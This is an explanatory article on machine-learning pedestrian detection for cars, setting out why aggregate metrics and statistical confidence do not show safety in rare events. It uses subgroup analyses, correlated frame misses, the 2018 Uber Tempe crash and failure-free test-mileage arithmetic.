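# Why average performance figures and statistical confidence do not show that machine-learning perception is safe in rare critical events

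## How perception errors are counted and what a safety claim requires

A perception system consists of sensors and software that turn measurements into a description of the surroundings. In a car, the measurements come from cameras, radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), and the description is a list of objects, such as a pedestrian 30 metres ahead walking to the left. Many such systems use machine learning for part of this work. Engineers collect images in which people have marked the pedestrians, and an optimisation procedure adjusts a neural network until its output agrees with the marks, so the engineers don't have to write rules for what a pedestrian looks like. Nobody can tell from inspecting the finished network how it will respond to a new image, so developers run it on images they kept out of training, called the test set, and summarise the results in a few figures.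 How much those figures support a safety claim depends on what they count and what the claim is about.

### From a camera frame to the brakes

A car with automatic emergency braking might have a camera that takes ten images, or frames, a second. Each frame is a grid of colour values. A neural network uses these values to compute many rectangles, called candidate boxes, and gives each one a score between 0 and 1. A higher score means a closer fit to what the network learned as "pedestrian". The software merges near-duplicates and discards every box that scores below a fixed threshold, such as 0.5. The remaining boxes are the detections for that frame.

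A tracking program then links detections across frames. If a box appears in roughly the expected place several times in a row, it becomes a track with a position and a speed. A box that appears only once usually doesn't become a track. The braking logic calculates whether and when the car will collide with the tracked object, and applies the brakes if the time left is too short. At 50 km/h the car travels about 1.4 metres between frames, so the system can tolerate a delay of a few frames but not one of two seconds.

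Tracking makes up for isolated misses but does little for a pedestrian whom the detector misses in frame after frame, and there is some evidence that misses come in runs. In a set of safety-argument templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) looked at published results on MOT16, a collection of street videos with 759 tracked objects. One of the best trackers found about 76% of the marked positions, yet it followed 21.9% of the objects for less than a fifth of their time in view. If each frame independently had a 24% chance of a miss, the chance of missing a person in at least nine out of ten frames would be about 2 in 100,000. Many of the lost objects were presumably small or half hidden, which would help explain the pattern, but a pedestrian missed for that reason could still step into the road.

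### Counting hits and misses

Testers score a detector by comparing its boxes with the boxes that people drew, known as the ground truth. The usual measure of agreement is intersection over union:

IoU = area inside both boxes ÷ area inside at least one of them

*Deep convolutional neural networks for pedestrian detection* (2015) follows the common convention that two boxes match if this ratio exceeds 0.5. A detection that matches a real pedestrian is a true positive (TP). A detection with no match is a false positive (FP), and a real pedestrian with no match is a false negative (FN), or miss. A true negative (TN) would be an empty spot correctly left unmarked, but an image has no countable number of such spots.

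This rule is crude. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that a box 41% too large in both dimensions gets the same overlap score, 0.5, as a box of the right size that is 18% off in each direction. A box with an overlap of 0.4 around a real pedestrian counts as two errors, one false positive and one miss, although braking for it would be right. The number of errors therefore doesn't show how many dangerous events occurred.

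From the counts come the basic metrics:

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of detections that are correct.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real pedestrians that the detector finds.
- Miss rate = FN / (TP + FN), which is 1 − recall.
- False positives per image = FP / number of images.

Systems that give a single yes or no for each input, such as "this scan shows a tumour", do have true negatives, so testers can also compute the false-positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), and the accuracy, which is the share of answers that are correct. Accuracy can mislead when the condition being detected is rare. If it occurs in 1% of inputs, a program that always answers "no" is 99% accurate.

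The threshold largely determines which kind of error a given detector makes. The counts below are invented and assume a test set of 1,000 images containing 400 pedestrians.

| Threshold | Found (TP) | Missed (FN) | False boxes (FP) | Precision | Recall | False positives per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 388 | 12 | 150 | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.150 |
| 0.5 | 368 | 32 | 32 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.032 |
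| 0.8 | 320 | 80 | 4 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.004 |

Every row uses the same network and images. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.2 reduces the number of missed pedestrians by 68 but adds 146 false boxes, some of which could cause needless emergency stops. Which error is worse depends on whether the vehicle has a driver. An attentive driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system missed, but can hardly undo a sudden full stop with a lorry close behind. In a driverless car, nobody can brake for the missed pedestrian.

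Error rates per image do not translate directly into events on the road. The 2015 pedestrian-detection paper treats 0.1 false positives per image as a reasonable working condition for a real system. At ten images a second, that is one false detection every second. A car could operate at this rate only because tracking and the check for a collision course remove nearly all false detections before they trigger braking.

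Researchers who want to compare networks without settling on a threshold sweep through all of them. Each threshold gives one pair of precision and recall, the pairs form a curve, and average precision is the area under it:

AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr

where p(r) is the best precision available at a recall of at least r. On COCO, a widely used benchmark with 80 categories of everyday objects, the recipe has more steps, which *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) sets out. Testers read the curve at 101 recall levels from 0 to 1, repeat the calculation for ten overlap limits from 0.50 to 0.95, and average over the limits and the categories. The recipe matters a good deal. In early 2021 the leading COCO detector scored 0.766 with the overlap limit at 0.5 and 0.588 on the average over all ten limits, according to Bloomfield and colleagues.

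Work on pedestrians often uses the log-average miss rate instead. *Cascaded information enhancement and cross-modal attention feature fusion for multispectral pedestrian detection* (2023) gives the calculation: take the miss rates m₁ to m₉ at nine points between 0.01 and 1 false positives per image, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, and compute

MR = exp[(1/9) Σ ln mᵢ]

which is their geometric mean. Average precision and the log-average miss rate are both aggregate metrics, single figures that summarise performance over a whole test set. They are good for ranking detectors. A car on the road, however, runs at one threshold, and for that reason Bloomfield and colleagues consider precision and recall at that threshold more relevant to a safety argument than average precision.

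### What a confidence interval says

A test set is a sample, and another sample would have given somewhat different counts. At the threshold of 0.5, the invented detector missed 32 of 400 pedestrians, or 8%. A 95% confidence interval for its true miss rate runs from roughly 5.5% to 11%. The 95% means that if testers drew many test sets in the same way and computed an interval from each, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true rate. To say that the true rate has a 95% probability of lying between 5.5% and 11%, testers would also need an assumption about how plausible each rate was before the test. Where only the upper end matters, as is usual in safety work, the same reasoning gives a confidence bound, which is an upper limit on the failure rate at a stated confidence level.

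The "true rate" is the average rate over an unlimited supply of images drawn the same way as the test images, from the same cities, seasons and cameras. If none of the test images showed snow, even a narrow confidence interval does not apply to snow. The interval also covers only the average over the whole mix of images, so it puts no limit on the miss rate for a particular group, such as people pushing bicycles at night.

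The standard calculation also assumes that the 400 pedestrians are 400 independent trials. Suppose they are 40 people, each of whom appears in ten consecutive frames. If the detector tends to find or miss the same person throughout, the test contains closer to 40 independent trials, and the correct confidence interval is much wider. Collecting more images of the same kind will narrow the interval but leave snowy streets untested.

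Engineers also call a detector's score its "confidence", but a score of 0.9 does not by itself mean that the detector is right nine times out of ten. Bloomfield and colleagues discuss two scoring methods for image classifiers that separated correct from incorrect answers about equally well, one with a cut-off around 0.7 and the other around 0.9. They conclude that a safety requirement has to prescribe error rates rather than a score, and that developers must find the matching cut-off again each time they retrain the network.

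### Hazards with and without a fault

Safety engineering defines safety in terms of harm to people. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) collects the definitions used in car industry standards. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a car that fails to brake for someone in its path. Severity is the extent of the harm, and risk combines severity with the probability that the harm occurs. Safety is the absence of unreasonable risk, and what counts as unreasonable ultimately depends on what society is prepared to accept. Recall takes no account of severity or risk, because each missed pedestrian counts as one false negative, whether the person is on the far pavement or 20 metres ahead in the lane.

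The older of the two main standards, ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), covers malfunctions, which include random hardware failures, such as a memory chip that flips a bit, and systematic failures, such as a programming mistake. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how well a driver could control it. The rating determines how strict the development process must be. The approach rests on the assumption that a car is safe if it does exactly what its designers intended.

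A pedestrian detector can break that assumption even when no component is faulty. The camera delivers a sharp image and the processor computes correctly, but the network gives a man in dark clothes against a low sun a score of 0.3. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which ISO now lists as due for revision, addresses such cases. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (2021) explains that functional safety under ISO 26262 concerns the vehicle's own components, while ISO 21448 also covers how well the sensors and software can interpret the vehicle's surroundings. ISO 21448 deals with risk from "functional insufficiencies". An insufficiency may lie in the specification, such as a missing requirement to handle an uncommon road sign, or in performance, such as a sensor range that is too short or a network that misclassifies its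 input.

An insufficiency does no damage until a triggering condition, some circumstance in the input or surroundings, activates it. ISO (2022) gives the example of a car on a motorway whose emergency braking misidentifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. The insufficiency is the poor classification, and the triggering condition is whatever made the network classify this sign, from this angle, as a vehicle. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes the trigger as a combination of conditions in the scene that makes one element produce a hazardously wrong output, which then contributes to dangerous behaviour of the whole vehicle. Low sun and dark clothes, for example, may each be harmless alone but form a trigger together.

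ISO 21448 excludes deliberate attacks, which are covered by the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434. This division is more useful for organizing standards than for analyzing detector failures, because a sticker designed to fool the network and a stain that happens to fool it can have the same effect on braking.

ISO 21448 classifies the scenarios a car may meet by whether they lead to hazardous behaviour and whether the developers know about them. For a pedestrian detector, the four resulting areas might contain the following.

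| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | An adult crosses in daylight; tests show that the car brakes in time | Low sun behind a pedestrian; engineers have seen misses and can work on them |
| **Unknown** | A costume nobody thought of, which the detector handles anyway | A costume nobody thought of, which the detector misses |

The aim of safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), according to *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024), is to reduce both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes how testers create test scenarios for known triggers by combining a triggering condition with a driving situation. Developers cannot write tests for triggers nobody has thought of, so they have to search for unknown unsafe scenarios on the road or in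 simulation and estimate how many remain unfound. Koopman and Widen note that the standard still assumes developers can complete their specifications sufficiently before the vehicle goes into service, which is a large assumption for open public roads.

### From a test score to a safety claim

ISO asks developers to define how much remaining risk is acceptable through an acceptance criterion, for instance no more than one accident per X kilometres, with X derived from traffic statistics. Developers then need a validation target to show that they meet the criterion, for instance no hazardous behaviour during an endurance run of Y hours. The definitions do not set X or Y, and they require "a sufficient level of confidence" without specifying one. A safety claim applies only within an operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and times of day for which the developers specified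 the system. The safety case combines these elements in a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

The units already show a gap. Recall refers to marked pedestrians in images, and an acceptance criterion refers to accidents per kilometre or per hour. To get from one to the other, divide the world into kinds of situation s. The average miss rate on a test set is

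Σ wₛ · mₛ

where wₛ is the share of test pedestrians who appear in situation s and mₛ is the miss rate there. The rate of serious harm from missed pedestrians is, in simplified form,

Σ fₛ · qₛ · hₛ

where fₛ is how often per hour the car meets situation s, qₛ is the chance that the detector fails there for long enough to matter, and hₛ is the chance that such a failure ends in serious harm. The frequencies fₛ make up the operational profile, the pattern of inputs in real use, and nothing guarantees that the test shares wₛ resemble it. A long failure is also a different event from a missed frame, so qₛ does not follow from mₛ without knowledge of how misses cluster. And a situation that is absent from the test set has wₛ = 0, so it contributes nothing to the average, whatever happens to the person in front of the car.

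Developers and people who read their results nevertheless often conclude that a system is safe in rare critical events because its average error on the test set is low, with high statistical confidence.

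## How average scores hide dangerous errors

Suppose developers test a pedestrian detector on 100,000 pedestrians and it misses 100. Its recall is 99.9%, and because the test is large, the 95% confidence interval is narrow, from about 99.88% to 99.92%. Suppose also that 200 of those pedestrians had a low sun behind them, and the detector missed 40 of the 200. Recall in low sun is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 74% to 85%. The detector misses people in low sun more than 300 times as often as everyone else, and this group makes up 0.2% of the test set but accounts for 40% of the misses.

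High confidence in the average puts only a loose limit on the group. The misses in a group can't outnumber the misses in the whole test, so

group miss rate ≤ average miss rate ÷ group's share of the test set

If a detector misses 0.1% of all the people in a test set, and people in low sun make up 0.2% of that set, it could miss up to 0.1% ÷ 0.2% = 50% of the people in low sun. Even if the average is known exactly, the miss rate in low sun could be anywhere from 0% to 50%. For a group that makes up 0.1% of the test set or less, the same average is compatible with the detector missing everyone in the group.

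The average can improve while performance on one group gets worse. Suppose a new version of the detector misses 30 people in ordinary light, down from 60, and 60 people in low sun, up from 40. Overall recall rises to 99.91%, but recall in low sun falls to 70%. A team that compares versions by overall recall would release the new one.

### Groups that do worse than the average

Medical imaging provided an early measured example. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) used the term "hidden stratification" for data containing unlabelled subgroups on which a model may perform much worse. One of their examples was a network that looks for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Its overall area under the ROC curve was 0.87, which means it had an 87% chance of giving a higher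 score to a random image with the condition than to a random image without it.

A radiologist reviewing the errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). The figure was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without one. The network had probably learned to detect the tube. About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, so the average mostly reflected performance on patients who had already been treated. The network did poorly on untreated cases, which can be fatal.

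Pedestrian detectors also miss some groups of people more often than others, and some of those groups are large. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians photographed from cars in 31 European cities. At a score threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22% of them on average. They missed people seen from the side 6.3 percentage points more often than people seen from behind and 3.0 points more often than those facing the car. They missed people with straight legs held together, as when waiting at a kerb, 6.8 points more often than people in a walking posture. When an object or another person hid a knee, hip or ankle, the miss rate was about 21 points higher.

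Someone crossing the road is usually side-on to the car, and someone behind a parked car usually has their legs hidden, so the extra misses fall on people a driver has particular reason to watch. Although side-on pedestrians made up 31% of the data, the overall miss rate doesn't show the gap, because many different combinations of group rates could produce the same overall rate. The gaps kept the same direction when the researchers left out small, distant pedestrians, so distance doesn't explain them.

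Lighting can make an even larger difference. Hsu, in *Verification and Validation of Machine Learning Applications in Advanced Driving Assistance Systems*, analysed track tests of eleven model-year-2020 cars, supervised by the US road-safety regulator. Each car drove at 40 km/h towards a moving or stationary mannequin. Across all eleven cars, the collision warning came on in 174 of 190 daytime trials (92%) and in 102 of 152 night trials with low-beam headlights (67%).

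Even those two figures are averages over very different cars. One car warned in all 18 of its daytime trials and in none of its 11 low-beam trials. Another warned in 15 of 19 trials when the mannequin stood in front of the car or walked away from it, but in none of 19 when the mannequin crossed the road, regardless of the light. The numbers per car are small, and 11 failures in 11 trials are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as high as 24%. But sampling error can hardly explain a change from 18 out of 18 to 0 out of 11. The tests covered the whole chain from camera to warning, so the fault may not always lie in the detector.

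### Misses that matter more than others

Recall counts every miss equally, so the less safe of two detectors can have the higher recall. The invented example below compares two detectors on 1,000 pedestrians, of whom 100 are close to the car and in or near its path.

| | Missed, of the 100 near the path | Missed, of the 900 others | Overall recall | Recall near the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 10 | 20 | 97% | 90% |
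| Detector B | 1 | 59 | 94% | 99% |

Detector A has higher overall recall, with half as many misses as the other detector, but it misses ten times as many of the people the car might hit.

One remedy is to score each distance range separately. In *Approach to Define the Reliability of Safety-Related Machine Learning Based Functions*, Si, Krini and colleagues propose one score for objects 10 to 20 metres away and another for objects 30 to 50 metres away. They chose these bands with braking distances in mind, which they put at 10 metres from 30 km/h and 29 metres from 50 km/h. Within each band, they combine precision, recall and box overlap in a weighted sum, with the largest weight on recall. They don't specify the weights. Most of the disagreement would be over these, since they determine how many needless stops to accept in order to avoid missing one person.

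Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, avoid general-purpose weights by starting from the accident. For each hazard, they identify the perception errors that could cause it and count only those. In their worked example, where the hazard is driving into a stopped car, the only error that counts is failing to detect the vehicle directly ahead. Errors on cyclists, oncoming traffic and parked cars count only towards the figures for other hazards.

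The overlap rule from the previous section has a similar weakness. Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021), in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, point out that a higher overlap score need not mean a safer detection. A box that covers 70% of a pedestrian and nothing else has an overlap score of 0.7, while a box with twice the pedestrian's area that contains the whole person scores only 0.5. If the car's planning software treats everything outside the box as free road, it may steer into the part of the person that the first box left uncovered, but the second box keeps the car clear. They therefore count a detection as safe only if the predicted box contains the whole labelled box. To meet this requirement, they measure how far boxes fall short on the training images and enlarge every later box by the largest factors found, which in their example are 1.9 times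 in width and 1.2 times in height. The car will then treat a good deal of empty road as occupied, and enlarging boxes does not protect a person who has no box.

All of these schemes require someone to decide in advance which objects matter, and that decision can be wrong. A person on the pavement becomes relevant when they step into the road. In the best-documented fatal failure of an automated car's perception, a metric that counted only people already in the car's lane would have ignored the pedestrian until a second and a half before the crash.

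### Scattered misses and long ones

Ten missed frames raise the miss rate by the same amount whether they are spread over a minute or come in a row. Tracking fills the gaps when the misses are spread out, but ten in a row leave the system without a detection for a full second.

Salay and colleagues worked out what this means for a car that approaches a stopped vehicle at 40 km/h. Their tracker drops an object after nine consecutive missed frames, and in the worst case a further five frames without braking make a collision unavoidable. A crash therefore takes at least 14 misses during an approach that lasts at most 55 frames. On 1,479 ordinary test frames their lidar detector missed the vehicle ahead 5.2% of the time. To allow for sampling error they used an upper limit of 6.7%. If each frame is an independent trial with miss probability p, the probability of 14 or more misses is

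P = Σ C(55, l) · pˡ · (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ˡ, summed from l = 14 to 55

where C(55, l) is the number of ways to choose l frames out of 55. For p = 0.067 this comes to about 1 in 90,000 approaches. A detector that misses one frame in twenty can thus be quite good at not missing a whole car.

That reassuring result assumes that misses in different frames are independent. Salay and colleagues say this assumption fails for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car once will probably miss it in every frame. Suppose one stopped vehicle in 1,000, perhaps a trailer with an odd shape, is missed in every frame. The miss rate per frame rises by only about a tenth of a percentage point, which would be hard to notice, but the chance of a dangerously long miss rises to at least 1 in 1,000 approaches, nearly 90 times the calculated figure. If the entire 5.2% miss rate came from vehicles that the detector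 never detects, that chance would be 1 in 19. If misses at the same rate were fully independent, it would be about 6 in 10 million. Two detectors with the same error per frame can therefore differ in error per encounter by a factor of more than 80,000.

Si and colleagues make the same assumption when they suggest a three-frame vote, which accepts an object if it appears in at least two frames. With a 90.2% chance of detection in each frame, the vote succeeds with probability 3 × 0.902² × 0.098 + 0.902³ = 97.3%. They state that this requires independent frames, but three frames taken within a third of a second show the same person in the same light and posture. If detection succeeds or fails in all three together, the vote still detects the person only 90.2% of the time.

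Perception can also fail across a sequence of frames even when the system misses no objects. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the car's software had recorded.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (km/h) | Label | Predicted path |
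|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 72 | Unknown object (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 72 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 72 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 | Switches between vehicle and unknown several times | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 72 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 72 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
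| 1.5 | 70 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 70 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; software recognises an emergency |
| 0.2 | 65 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; alarm sounds for the operator |

The sensors detected the woman when she was still more than 100 metres away, and the system tracked her until the impact. But each time the software changed its label for her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It then couldn't calculate her direction of movement, so it treated her as stationary. When a label lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software predicted her path from how objects with that label usually move, which for vehicles and bicycles is along their lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had made no provision for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. For more than four seconds,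 the software therefore had her position but did not predict that she would walk into the car's path.

When the label changed to "bicycle", 2.6 seconds before impact, there was still time to stop. She was about 50 metres away. The system could brake at up to 7 m/s² and build up to that at a limited rate, which implies a stopping distance of about 42 metres from 72 km/h. At 1.2 seconds before impact, she was about 22 metres away, which was too close for the car to stop.

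The usual metrics are poor measures of what went wrong in this sequence. Recall is close to perfect if a tester counts any box around the woman as a hit. Requiring the label "pedestrian" lowers it to zero, which would at least signal a problem. But a detector that had called her a bicycle from beginning to end would also score zero, even though the software would then have kept her full track. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and those drives had not revealed the danger either. The operator, who was supposed to catch such failures, was looking down at a phone.

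After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In the company's simulation, the new version recognised the victim as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and avoided the collision. The developers already knew which case they had to solve, so the simulation is better evidence that they diagnosed the failure correctly than that the new software works well in general.

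### Fewer false alarms, more misses

Raising a detector's score threshold reduces false positives but increases misses, sometimes sharply. F2DNet, one of the detectors that Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested, missed 11% of pedestrians at a threshold of 0.25 and 40% at 0.75. The gap in miss rate between people standing with their legs together and people in a walking posture also grew, from 2.9 to 10.8 percentage points. A developer who reports few false alarms but not the miss rate at the same threshold has not shown that the detector is safe for pedestrians.

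Ignoring false positives would be just as wrong. Si and colleagues treat low precision mainly as a matter of passenger comfort, though they note that it may cause needless emergency braking. Such braking makes a rear-end collision more likely, and this was already the most common type of crash in Uber's test fleet. In the eighteen months before the Tempe crash, the fleet had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The NTSB did not attribute these to false detections, so the figures don't measure the danger of needless braking.

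The Tempe car shows how a remedy for one type of error can worsen the other. Uber was concerned that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently, so its engineers programmed a pause. When the software detected an emergency, it held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. In Tempe it detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then waited one second. By then, braking within the system's limits could not have prevented the collision. It could have reduced the impact speed, but the system was designed not to use emergency braking for that purpose alone. Uber later removed the pause and reported no increase in false alarms. However, it was then testing at no more than 40 km/h, down from 72 km/h, so false alarms might still have increased at the old speed.

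### What averages are good for, and where splitting them stops

Aggregate metrics are still useful for ranking detectors and identifying bad ones. A good average doesn't show that a detector is safe, but a bad average is enough to show that it isn't, because at least one group must have a miss rate as high as the average. At a threshold of 0.25, one of the eight detectors missed 34% of pedestrians overall, which makes it unfit to be a car's only means of finding them.

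Better averages also tend to help the worse-off groups. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that detectors with lower overall miss rates generally had smaller gaps between groups, and the best detector, Cascade R-CNN, had the smallest. This is partly arithmetic, because a detector that misses few people has little room for large gaps. Cascade R-CNN missed 5.6% of people overall, with a gap of 2.5 percentage points between side-on and back-facing people. Relative to the overall miss rate, that gap is larger than the 9.8-point gap of the detector that missed 34%. But the chance of going undetected matters more to a person crossing the road, and it was far lower with Cascade R-CNN.

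Splitting an average score by group can expose errors that the average hides, but only if the data include a label for the group, and often nobody recorded one. Hsu reviewed eight public collections of pedestrian images and found that three included people at night, but none recorded whether the headlights were on low or high beam. No analysis of those labels could have revealed the low-beam failures that appeared on the test track.

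Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding unlabelled groups. Experts can list the relevant groups in advance and label the test images accordingly, but they will miss any group they don't think of. They can also look through the errors for patterns, which is how the chest drains were found, but a rare group may produce too few errors to show a pattern. Finally, a program can sort the images into clusters by the network's internal values and flag clusters with many errors. This worked well on the chest X-rays, where 84% of images in the low-error cluster showed a drain, against 17% in the high-error cluster. On a collection of bone and joint X-rays, it barely separated the known groups.

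The problem is still unsolved in 2026. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the groups on which medical systems fail often don't match the information developers have on file. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives another reason why clustering may fail. Training pushes a network to ignore variations irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as slight differences in how a machine took the image. The network's internal values may then contain little information about those differences, even where they cause errors.

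Where labels exist, dividing the data into subgroups soon leaves few cases in each. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also examined a network for hip fractures that detected 98.1% of fractures overall and 90.0% of subtle ones. It missed about four of the 38 subtle fractures, and the 95% interval for its recall on that group runs from roughly 76% to 96%. Combining conditions shrinks the groups faster. Of the 200 people in low sun, perhaps 60 are side-on to the car, and perhaps 12 of those wear dark clothes. If the detector finds 10 of the 12, its true recall for such people could be anywhere from about 52% to 98%. A useful limit would need far more cases, as calculated in the next section.

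Sparse data on one group of scenes can dominate the safety estimate for the whole system. In their calculation for the stopped car, Salay and colleagues separated crowded scenes from ordinary ones. The detector missed the vehicle ahead in three of only 67 crowded frames, or 4.5%, slightly less than in ordinary scenes. But with so few frames, the upper confidence limit on the miss rate was 11%, and crowded scenes contributed 89% of the estimated risk despite making up only 3.5% of the data. Even the 11% limit is too low, because they calculated it with a normal approximation, which works badly for three misses. An exact binomial calculation gives a limit of about 15%, which raises the estimated chance of a dangerously long miss in a crowded scene from 0.2% to about 3.6%.

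## How much failure-free testing a claim about rare failures needs

A test with no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. A detector that misses one pedestrian in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of finding 1,000 in a row. The failure rate that testers can rule out after such a test depends on how many trials they ran.

### The rule of three

Suppose a detector misses each pedestrian with probability p, independently of all the others. It then finds n pedestrians in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, testers look for the value of p at which such a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

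(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. A claim of fewer than 1 miss in 100 requires testing on 300 pedestrians without a miss, and a claim of fewer than 1 in 10,000 requires 30,000. The confidence level matters much less than the claimed rate, since raising it from 95% to 99% only changes the 3 to 4.6.

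*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) applies this rule to machine-learned object detection in lidar data. Testers need the full number of independent units for each triggering condition, and a unit may be a whole recorded sequence rather than a frame. If they choose a score threshold on one part of the data and test it on another, a 5% error probability requires at least 3/p units in the first part and 3.7/p in the second. Showing that the performance target does not hold under a condition takes less data, since a few units with many errors can be enough.

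### What a few failures cost

If a test produces k failures, testers look for the value of p at which k or fewer failures would happen 5% of the time:

Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k

| Failures seen | 95% upper bound | Bound after 50,000 trials | Trials needed to claim less than 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 0.6 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 0.9 in 10,000 | 47,000 |
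| 2 | 6.3/n | 1.3 in 10,000 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 1.6 in 10,000 | 78,000 |

A detector that misses two of 50,000 pedestrians has an observed miss rate of 0.4 in 10,000, but the upper confidence bound on its true miss rate is three times as high. *CORE-RL* (2026) shows the same pattern for a simulated robot held to a much lower standard. Claiming a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 runs if none fails and 132 if three do.

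A team that plans only the minimum test therefore needs a system much better than its claim to be likely to pass. Suppose the team wants to claim fewer than 1 miss in 10,000 pedestrians, and the detector's true miss rate is half that. The detector has only a 22% chance of detecting all 30,000 pedestrians in the test. To have a 95% chance, its true miss rate would have to be nearly 60 times lower than the claimed limit.

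After a failure, developers usually want to correct the system and carry on, but the earlier trials tested the old version. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a bad fix can make software worse by any amount, so confidence in the fix has to come from another long run without failures. They also found diminishing returns from testing and fixing. After 40 failures of a command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the updated estimate. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first. The remaining faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves average reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

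### Failures inside a rare condition

A limit on the miss rate within one condition needs enough encounters with that condition. Let q be the share of pedestrians a car meets who appear under it, and let f be the miss rate that testers want to rule out there. They need 3/f such pedestrians without a miss, and on average one turns up in every 1/q encounters. The total is therefore

n ≈ 3 / (f · q)

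Suppose that 1 pedestrian in 100,000 stands in front of a low sun on a wet road that reflects the sunlight into the camera. To claim that the detector misses fewer than 1% of these people, which is not a demanding target, testers need 300 of them and must record about 30 million pedestrians to find that many.

A test set of 50,000 pedestrians would contain, on average, 0.5 people of this kind, and there is a 61% chance that it would contain none. So the test would probably not reveal the problem even if the detector missed every such person.

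The figure of 30 million applies when testers wait for the condition to occur. If they know about the condition and can stage it realistically, 300 independent trials are enough. This reduction is the main attraction of targeted tests, but testers can't stage a condition that nobody has thought of.

### Road deaths and flight hours

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, is the best-known application of this arithmetic to cars. Kalra and Paddock asked how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Their benchmark was the human record in the United States in 2013, which was 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

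| What the test should show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than that of human drivers, if no such event occurs in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20%, if it equals that of human drivers | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate below that of human drivers, if it is truly 20% lower (with an 80% chance that the test succeeds) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

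The first row comes from the rule of three, which gives 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5, 400 and 500 years to complete the three tests for deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't show safety by test driving alone before they release a car, at least for deaths and injuries.

Several assumptions in "Driving to Safety" make the task look easier than it is. The paper treats the human death rate as fixed and known, although the rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. It notes that many injuries and crashes go unreported. It also assumes that the failure rate stays constant throughout the test, whereas developers keep changing the software. The confidence level it uses, however, makes the task look harder. The car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence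 for components, which would reduce the 275 million miles to about 64 million.

The assumption of a 100-car fleet is the easiest to challenge. In December 2025, a contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The calculation is correct, but people would already depend on those cars. Driving a large fleet can eventually reveal its death rate, but the calculation does not show how anyone could know that rate before release.

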